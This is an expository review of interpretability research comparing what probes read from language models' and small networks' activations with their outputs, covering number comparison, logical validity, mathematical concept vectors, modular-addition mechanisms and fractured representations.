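*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) compares what can be read from language models' activations with the models' answers to questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Models can usually convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and tell that 570 is less than 580, but they often fail when one question requires both steps.

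The researchers first trained regression probes to predict the base-two logarithm of each number, which is about 9.15 for 570 and 9.18 for 580. A probe on Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3% of the number's value on simple artificial prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Even the smaller error is about 13 for the number 570, which is more than the difference between 570 and 580, so this probe is too imprecise to compare numbers that close.

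A probe trained on numbers in both notations explained over 99.8% of the variation in their logarithms. A probe trained on one notation and tested on the other explained only 56% or 34%, depending on which notation it was trained on. Many directions fit the training numbers in one notation, and nothing in the training favored one that also fits the other, so the drop doesn't show that the model keeps two unrelated records of size. Still, success on numbers written like "570" alone would have been poor evidence that the model records size independently of notation.

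They then trained a classifier to predict from the activations at the end of the question which of the two numbers was larger. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct results for five of the seven models probed.

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 |
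| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 |

A weighted sum of Mistral-7B's activations identifies the larger number 96% of the time, even though the model's score on a benchmark of these questions would suggest that it can't tell which is larger. The probe had an advantage, however, because it was trained on the task, while the model saw one worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on such questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use information they already had, or it may have improved that information.

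The researchers went one step further and added the probe's error to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting the next token, the second is the probe's error in picking the larger number, and β was 0.02. Average accuracy rose to 95%, though one model did slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The result shows that training a model to separate the two cases internally tends to help. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not change any activations while a model was answering, so the result doesn't show that the original models used the direction the probe had found.

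All the probed models had seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly, but its activations aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison.

### Hidden knowledge or a badly set threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a model's habit of choosing the same position can hide information that has reached its output. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second of two numbers, whatever the numbers were.

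Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. The researchers also looked at its margin, the raw score for YES minus the raw score for NO. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero.

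To compare the probe with the margin they used AUC, short for area under the curve, which measures how well a score ranks two groups:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{valid}} > s_{\text{invalid}})$$

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid argument gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three valid arguments have margins of 9, 7 and 5, and three invalid ones have margins of 6, 3 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs, only the valid argument at 5 and the invalid one at 6 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all six and gets half wrong. With a threshold of 4 instead of zero, it would get five of the six right.

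The actual results were similar. The AUC was 0.887 for the margin and 0.964 for a probe tested on logical structures absent from its training data. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and the researchers chose the new threshold using different structures from those they tested it on. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by lowering all the margins without changing their order much.

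Villuri and colleagues use the two measurements to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Situation | Probe | Margin | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A new threshold |
| Concealed | High AUC | About 0.5 | Access to activations |
| Not detected | Low AUC | Low AUC | Nothing in the activations that the probe can find |

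Bad calibration accounted for most of the gap for Qwen3-0.6B. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model, but only 0.008 for the 8B model in the same family. Another task required the models to follow an ant's moves on a grid and check its final position. With four to six moves, the smallest model's margin and probe both scored close to chance (0.54 and 0.58), which suggests that the model had not worked out the position at all.

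Some of the 0.964 also reflects how plausible the conclusions sounded, because a probe on activations from runs without the premises still reached 0.82. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from pairs of true and false conclusions that contained the same words but swapped the roles of two things. For these pairs, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

An answer can also be marked wrong because it lacks the expected word. The 8B model scored 85% and the 4B model from the same family scored 93%, because 113 of the larger model's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers forced a choice between the two words, the larger model did slightly better than the smaller one.

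The tendency to pick the second number also looks like bad calibration, and comparing the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B give to the two numbers would help test this. If the right number tended to get a relatively higher probability, anyone who can see the model's output probabilities could detect the knowledge that the probes found.

### Concept vectors for 201 mathematical concepts

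*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) examines whether activations also reflect something less simple than size and order, namely how concepts such as "group", "ring" and "metric space" are related. The study covers 201 concepts, including 101 structures, 35 techniques such as induction, and 18 particular objects such as the integers. It mainly uses two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

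For each concept, another language model wrote up to 90 short texts that use the concept, with instructions not to name it. Gangloff ran the models on these texts, recorded the activations at the last token, and computed a concept vector:

$$v_c = \mu_c - \bar{\mu}$$

The first term, μ_c, is the average activation over texts about concept c, and the second is the average of μ_c over all concepts. A new text scores high on "group" if its activations point in the direction of the vector for "group".

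On this measure, the models' activations separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 in the middle and later layers. Gangloff also built vectors from the words alone, giving more weight to words that occur in few other texts, and these reached 0.98. The activations were at a disadvantage because they came from a single token in each text, but averaging them over all the tokens still gave only 0.95 to 0.97.

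Mathematical definitions provide a stricter test, since they fix which concepts include which. Every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. A text about fields is therefore also about rings, while a text about rings usually isn't about fields. Gangloff measured this with a ratio:

$$r(c \to c') = \frac{\text{average score of texts about } c \text{ on } v_{c'}}{\text{average score of texts about } c' \text{ on } v_{c'}}$$

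If concept vectors reflected inclusion, r(field → ring) should be larger than r(ring → field). Across 520 such pairs, the ratio was larger in the predicted direction only 54% to 59% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Texts about a structure also scored no higher on more general structures that include it than on unrelated structures equally far away.

The ratios did fall with distance in the network of definitions. In the 7B model, they averaged 0.42 for a general structure three steps away and 0.26 for one five steps away. Word counts showed the same decline, and when Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that word counts could predict, no decline remained. So fields and rings may have similar vectors simply because texts about them use similar words.

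Combining the vectors for the concepts in a structure's definition, such as "semigroup" and "identity element" for a monoid, did not closely reproduce the structure's own vector. The best combination explained only about 20% of that vector, compared with 12% to 17% for concepts chosen at random.

Steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the activations, had weak effects. It changed the text only within a narrow range of strengths, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. When the 7B model was writing about a specific concept, adding the vector of a more general one raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. The name hardly ever appeared in responses to prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?" Similar vectors for emotions are much closer to the directions that make a model write the emotion's name, which may be why steering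 works better for emotions.

Gangloff also tracked the vectors in 360 of the models' chains of thought. The vectors indicated which technique a solution used, such as induction, but the words of the solution did so about equally well. How strongly a technique's vector was active didn't predict whether the answer would be right.

### The integers, S₃ and abelian groups

These negative results might mean that the models don't represent which concepts include which, or only that concept vectors are a poor way to detect those relations. Gangloff tested this with objects that belong to one structure but not to a closely related one.

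A group is abelian if the order in which its elements are combined never matters. The integers are an abelian group under addition, because a + b = b + a. The symmetric group S₃, which consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not abelian. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB. Gangloff calls such a case, a group that is not abelian, a near miss.

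The concept vector for "abelian group" failed on this example, since texts about S₃ scored higher on it than texts about the integers (ℤ). Gangloff's explanation is that S₃ is the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it largely discuss whether order matters. The vector measures how much a text is about the concept rather than whether the object has the property. For the same reason, "ℤ is not a field" scored about the same as "ℤ is a field".

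A probe did much better. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c" and trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether each was true. The training data excluded statements about the structure used for testing, so to succeed on abelian groups, the probe had to rely on something in the activations that also distinguished true statements from false ones about fields, trees and metric spaces.

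For statements about near misses and true members, the probe's AUC was about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. An AUC of 0.98 means that the probe scored the true statement higher in about 98 of 100 pairs of one true and one false statement. The same kind of probe on word counts had an AUC of 0.20 when Gangloff held out a structure and 0.58 with an object held out.

Gangloff also compared the probe's scores on pairs of statements. The probe should score "ℤ is an abelian group" higher than "S₃ is an abelian group", and reverse the order when both statements contain "not". Of 72 such comparisons, drawn from six pairs of objects, the probe got 66 or 68 right in the 7B model, depending on the layer, and all 72 in the 32B model. A further control ruled out the possibility that the probe had only learned which objects belong to many structures. When Gangloff removed the information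 about the structure from the activations, the AUC fell below 0.5.

The probe's success shows that the models carry information about membership that the original concept vectors did not capture. Gangloff captured some of it with a different kind of vector, built from activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", before the model had read the name of the structure. Each vector was the average activation for members minus the average for non-members. On new objects, these vectors separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89. The original vectors therefore failed at least partly because of the choice of texts and tokens.

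The probe seems to have found a general signal that a statement is true, rather than a representation of abelian groups in particular. The models may simply have recalled that S₃ isn't abelian, which many algebra textbooks mention. Gangloff's interventions changed concept vectors and the directions for concepts' names, not the probe's direction, so they don't show whether the models use this signal to answer questions.

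### Benchmark scores broken down by concept

Internal features can also help show where a model loses marks. An overall score may hide large differences between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 54% on MATH overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation with a few features chosen from tens of thousands. A language model then gives each feature a label, such as "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". For each feature c, the researchers compute an average of the model's marks on a benchmark, weighted by how active the feature was on each question:

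$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here m_i is the mark on question i, from 0 to 1, and s_{c,i} is the feature's average activation over the question's tokens. Suppose the addition feature has activations of 8, 1 and 1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first wrong. Its ordinary score is 67%, but its score for addition is (1 + 1)/10 = 20%.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The addition operator was among the concepts with low scores. This does not show that the model represents addition badly, because the feature may be most active on questions with long calculations, which are harder for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty, and they warn that an active concept isn't evidence of competence with it. As with Gangloff's concept vectors, the activation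 indicates what a question is about, and only the benchmark scores are evidence of whether the model can answer it.

The scores were stable when the researchers repeatedly left out a random fifth of the questions, so the weak spots are probably not due to chance, though the questions' difficulty may still influence them. The method is most useful for deciding which questions to write next, such as additions of varying length that are otherwise equally hard.

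### When the label coincides with the format

A probe can reach 100% accuracy without detecting the property it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 750 problems of three kinds, each from a different benchmark: deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0, inductive problems from ARC-Challenge, and abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from αNLI. A linear probe at layer 32 sorted the problems into these three categories with 100% accuracy.

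But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in vocabulary, layout and number of answer options. A probe that identifies LogiQA problems by their style will also score 100% on "deductive". When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

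The experiment can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format, because the source label and the reasoning label were identical. Removing one also removed the other, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had three quite different ways of reasoning. The researchers mention that the procedure may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work.

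They also tried to steer the model from one kind of reasoning to another, but this worked no better than pushing the activations in random directions. That test used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study gives good reason to distrust probes that compare different benchmarks, but it does not settle whether the model reasons in different ways. Gangloff's statements about ℤ and S₃ avoid the problem because the true and false statements have the same form.

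### Copied, mixed or computed

Even with a uniform format, a probe for an intermediate result can succeed when the model hasn't computed it. For example, a problem might say that Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. A model that directly answers 47 never writes down the intermediate total of 60. If a probe recovers 60 from the activations, the model may have added the numbers, or the activations may contain copies of both 30s that the probe can add itself.

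Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, first shows that probes can easily miss copied digits. Merin made ten versions of each of a set of GSM8K word problems, differing in only one digit, so any difference between their activations at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. After subtracting the average over the ten versions, a probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of at least 0.79 in each of the four models tested. An ordinary probe, which is given one problem at a time, had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.27, compared with 0.10 for guessing. With about 45,000 training questions, it reached at most 0.52. The ordinary probe's low accuracy was therefore not evidence that the activations lacked the digit.

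Irrelevant numbers and even a colour word left similar traces at the end of the prompt. A successful probe for a computed value may therefore be using copies of the inputs. Merin's protocol asks three main questions about such a value:

- **Copied?** The probe has to do better than one that has only separate codes for each input.
- **Mixed?** Activations can combine the inputs in a general way that makes a + b and a − b equally easy to recover. Merin therefore changes the story so that someone takes stickers from Maya instead of giving her more. If the model computes the intermediate value, its activations should now reflect a − b rather than a + b.
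- **Used?** Merin replaces the part of the activations that carries the value with the same part from another problem, after excluding the copied digits, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, the intermediate value passed the tests for copying and mixing at the token just before the last digit of the answer, but the signal was tiny. On addition problems, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and a − b explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, they explained 0.1% and 0.8%. Merin points out that the model might also have worked out 47 first, since 47 plus the copied 13 gives 60 again. Replacing the value changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model used the value.

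The clearest case of readable but unused information comes from a question about geography. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country, without naming the country. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with an accuracy of at least 0.92 from layer 12 on. But replacing all the activations at that token with those for a city in another country didn't change the answer, at any layer tested up to layer 20. At the city's name, replacing only the part of the activations that represented the country switched the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

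When Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step arithmetic problems without writing out any steps, a probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the intermediate result with an accuracy of up to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. But replacing all the activations at that token never changed the model's answer.

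## Small networks whose method of calculation is fully known

Researchers can find out which activations produce an answer much more easily in a small network that does only one task than in a large language model. If the task has a few thousand possible questions, they can test the network on all of them, and if the network has only a layer or two, they can sometimes work out the whole calculation from question to answer. They can then check how much they could have learned about that calculation from the score alone.

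The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because 14 is two hours past 12. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 5 ≡ 2 (mod 12). Researchers mostly use clocks with a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

### A network that adds angles

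In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, going through this set 40,000 times, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right but kept doing badly on the sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

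Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, as a clock face does, and records the position with two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It then combines the coordinates of the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

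On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The coordinates are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5, and the identities give (0.5, 0.87) for the sum, which is the position of 60°, or 2 o'clock. Adding the angles gives the same position, since 270° + 150° = 420°, a full circle plus 60°.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is at the angle of the sum:

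$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. On the 12-hour clock, the score for 9 + 5 is 1 at c = 2, about 0.87 at c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 at c = 8.

With 113 hours, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one on a single circle. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, each with a different step between neighbouring numbers. Only the right answer scores well on all five. On one circle the step is 14/113 of a full turn, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. On another the step is 35/113 of a turn, and the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues call the five step sizes the network's key frequencies.

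### How interventions confirmed the method

The researchers first noticed the method because the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. This pattern alone would be no stronger evidence than a successful probe, so they also changed the network to test whether it depended on the waves.

They measured the effect of each change by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been noise that made the predictions slightly worse. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with values from a trigonometric formula, and accuracy did not change.

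The strictest test involved ten directions in the activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the sum at each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

These directions meet Yetman's conditions for a representation much more clearly than anything the probing studies found in larger models, because the network's correct answers depend on them. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

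### What the scores missed during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they went back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training. At each stage they deleted the key frequencies from the output scores and measured the loss on the training sums. If the network was recalling memorized answers, deleting the frequencies should raise the loss only slightly, because memorized answers don't depend on these particular frequencies. In a second test, they kept only the key frequencies to see how well the unfinished method worked by itself.

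| Passes through the training set | Accuracy on training sums | Accuracy on unseen sums | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Low | Memorizing the training sums |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low | Building the trigonometric method alongside the memorized answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | Discarding the memorized answers |

The network's training score was perfect when it only recalled answers, when it combined recall with trigonometry, and when it had switched fully to trigonometry. So anyone who tested it on sums from its training data, as happens when a benchmark is contaminated, would have seen the same score at all three stages.

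The score on unseen sums, by contrast, could understate what the network had learned. It was low after 1,400 passes, when the network had no general method for adding. It was still low after 9,000, when the method was largely in place but the memorized answers interfered with it, so a low score at that point was poor evidence that the network lacked a way to add.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks a network's parameters, helps explain the change. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than memorizing sums does, so once the method works, weight decay pushes the network towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later research that treats grokking as a competition between memorizing and the general method. From this account, the researchers correctly predicted that a network could also go back from the general method to memorizing, which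 they call ungrokking.

Nanda's network didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and when the researchers trained it on enough sums, it learned the remaining sums at the same time. The measurements depend on knowing the final method, so researchers can't use them to predict when a different network will start to generalize. Other researchers have found grokking outside such artificial tasks, but they haven't found a mechanism they could describe as completely.

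### A second way to add on a clock

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that seemed not to use this multiplication. They trained many small transformers to add numbers on a 59-hour clock and kept only those that got 100% of the unseen sums right. Some seemed to add angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock method. Others took the average of the two positions, which is a point inside the circle, and worked out the answer from its direction. They call this the Pizza method because it amounts to finding which slice of the disc the point falls in.

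The table shows what averaging does to four sums on a 12-hour clock. The answer to all four is 2.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 210° and 210° | 210° | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | None | 0 |

The directions 210° and 30° are opposite ends of one line through the centre, and doubling either gives 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can double a direction t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for a network's layers to compute. The score for an answer c becomes

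$$\text{score}(c)=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the Clock score multiplied by the distance of the average from the centre. The angles for 9 and 5 are 120° apart, so that distance is the cosine of 60°, which is 0.5.

The method fails for 10 + 4 because the two positions cancel out. They also cancel out for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the answers are different. A second circle with steps of 60° helps, because 10 and 4 are at the same point on it and their average is as far from the centre as possible. But this circle only narrows the answer down to 2 or 8, since hours that are six apart share a point. On a 59-hour clock, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and every circle has a separate point for each number. Pairs that nearly cancel out on one circle can be close together on another, so one circle can work where another fails.

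### How the researchers told the methods apart

Because accuracy was the same, Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements, which they report in most detail for two networks. The network they classified as Pizza had fixed attention, so it could not vary how much it drew on each of the two numbers. The network they classified as Clock had ordinary attention, which gives a network a way to multiply.

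The first test measured how the output scores respond to small changes in the internal code for each number. If a network uses only the average of the two codes, the same change to either code should have the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

Another test used the distance between the two numbers. In the Pizza method, the right answer should score lower when the numbers are nearly opposite. The test's measure is close to 0 when this distance accounts for most of the variation in the right answer's score and close to 1 when it accounts for little. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

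They also removed all but one of a network's circles. The Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 33%, and its accuracy on pairs of numbers certain distances apart fell to zero. The Clock network also made mistakes with a single circle, but its accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91% right and the Clock network 100%. When the Pizza network had only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

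Some of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs, so a test that recorded the score of every possible answer could have told the two networks apart. Recording only whether each answer was right would not have been enough.

The method a network learned depended on details that no benchmark would reveal. As the researchers gradually strengthened attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

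### Whether there are really two methods

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks of each kind and studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. The inputs to the Clock network's neurons formed a filled disc, almost identical to the Pizza network's, whereas adding angles as described should produce points on the edge of a circle. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in both networks. The researchers conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

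*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the network selects the candidate common to all the groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if an hour on a 12-hour clock leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 and when divided by 3, it must be 2. According to the paper, however, the two kinds of network differ at a lower level.

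Part of the disagreement is therefore about how detailed a description of a mechanism should be. For example, suppose two people add long numbers column by column, one starting from the right and the other from the left. They use the same method under a coarse description but different methods under a more detailed one. The new analysis weakens Clock and Pizza as an example of two unrelated mechanisms, but the two networks still differ measurably in how they respond to changes.

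Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examine networks that receive the codes for the two numbers side by side instead of added together. They find that the inputs to these networks' neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four coordinates to describe instead of two. Zhong and colleagues had trained networks of this kind to full accuracy and found that they behaved very differently from those that added the codes. So even if Clock and Pizza turn out to be one method, networks with perfect scores can still arrange the numbers differently internally.

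### One picture, two kinds of network

Addition networks that work differently may still be equally well organized. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a perfect output can also come from badly organized internals. Each of their networks draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One can also picture each neuron's activations by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

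The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and the program made slightly altered copies of the networks that generated them. Over many generations, people bred pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each network in a standard layered form without changing its calculations. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random parameters, until it produced the same picture. They trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce error.

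The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their neurons show different patterns. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the face match from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patches, and nothing is symmetric until the final output.

In the bred networks, changing a single parameter could open the skull's mouth, make it wink, or swing the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these changes to print, but they also published the full set.

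They call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent, such as the apple's stem and its body, affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between them. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, the bred skull network would be much closer to understanding.

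### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models may also have fractured and entangled representations, but most of their direct evidence comes from networks that draw one picture each. Their evidence about language models is mainly behavioural. For example, in all three attempts at each question, GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. They take this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for office supplies and animals, but a single adding procedure could also fail if the model misread one of the quantities. They also cite the drops in scores on GSM-Symbolic, though later analyses explained many of those by harder arithmetic or chance.

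GPT-4 counted the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues point out that the model could have come to use one procedure for everything, or it could have gained more separate procedures that together covered more cases. They are right, but this means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis that models use separate procedures. Only evidence from inside the models could test it.

Kumar and colleagues did draw one prediction about behaviour from the hypothesis. They expected fractured models to perform poorly at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data to compensate. The new proofs of 2026 count against this, at least in mathematics. Either the leading models are less fractured than the hypothesis suggests, or fracture does less harm than they expected.

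The comparison between the two skulls is also uneven. The people who bred the skull knew what faces look like and may have favoured networks whose variations made sense to them. The trained network had one picture to copy, and a still image of a skull doesn't show that mouths open. For Kumar and colleagues, the surprising part is that a network could become so well organized without examples of such changes.

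Another possibility is that the trained network is orderly but single neurons don't show it, since a feature may be a direction across many neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by viewing the activations along other directions and by changing many parameters at once, but the trained skull network still looked disorderly.

Nanda's addition network is a better counterexample to any claim that gradient descent always produces disordered representations, because ordinary training with weight decay gave it one compact method for all its sums. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that grokking might repair fractured representations, but note that it depends on the right amount of data and weight decay and may be harder to achieve in a model learning many abilities at once.

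### Later experiments on order and disorder

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce partly orderly picture networks under the right conditions. When they kept the wiring of a bred network and retrained its other parameters, some neurons became symmetric. They also took fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made its remaining neurons more regular. They scored each network by the share of its parameters that they could change slightly while an image-recognition model still recognized the object in the picture. Their method scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard ways of removing connections scored zero. It also needed the right number of layers, which differed from picture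 to picture.

Human taste may not be essential to the orderly networks either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used AI models instead of people to do the choosing. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained, but its parameters didn't control separate features such as the eyes or mouth.

In the follow-up *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to make gradient descent itself favour order. Two of them had also proposed the original hypothesis. The team trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first. The first was trained both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to compress, which encourages regular patterns. With this change, a network trained to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular neurons.

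The method was also tested on division modulo 97. In a typical run with weight decay alone, a small transformer learned the training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalize to the others. Adding the second network reduced the median number of steps needed to generalize by a factor of about 12. This is the best evidence so far that order inside a network affects learning, although the step count excludes training the second network. Both versions ended with at least 99% accuracy on unseen problems, so their final scores would not have shown which one was trained with the second network.

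None of these experiments measures how fractured a large language model's representations are. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) argues from theory, without experiments, that training for accurate prediction systematically produces fractured representations. Sheppard and colleagues mention recent work by Nick Cammarata suggesting that networks' internals are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They add that most such research describes representations without judging how good they are.

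### What a complete test leaves open

Addition on a 59-hour clock has only 3,481 possible sums, so a test can include all of them and one picture can show all of a network's answers. Small networks that get every sum right, or nearly every sum, still differ in how they calculate the answers. Even on a complete test, then, an equal score doesn't establish that two networks use the same method.

A short mathematical argument shows that this must be so for any network with more than one layer. Suppose the early layers compute g₁ and the later layers compute g₂ from the result. For any reversible change h to the activations in between,

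$$g_2\big(g_1(x)\big)=\big(g_2\circ h^{-1}\big)\big((h\circ g_1)(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side describes a network with different activations but exactly the same outputs. *Learning the identity* (2026) states that the version a network learns depends on its starting point and training. It also found that training favours certain solutions over others, even for the simple task of copying input to output.

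Many of these differences are harmless, such as when h doubles every activation and the next layer halves them again. The Pizza network's dependence on distance matters more, because it determines which sums go wrong when part of the network is missing. The disorder in the trained skull affects what happens when the network has to change. A score taken under one set of conditions reveals neither the dependence on distance nor the disorder.

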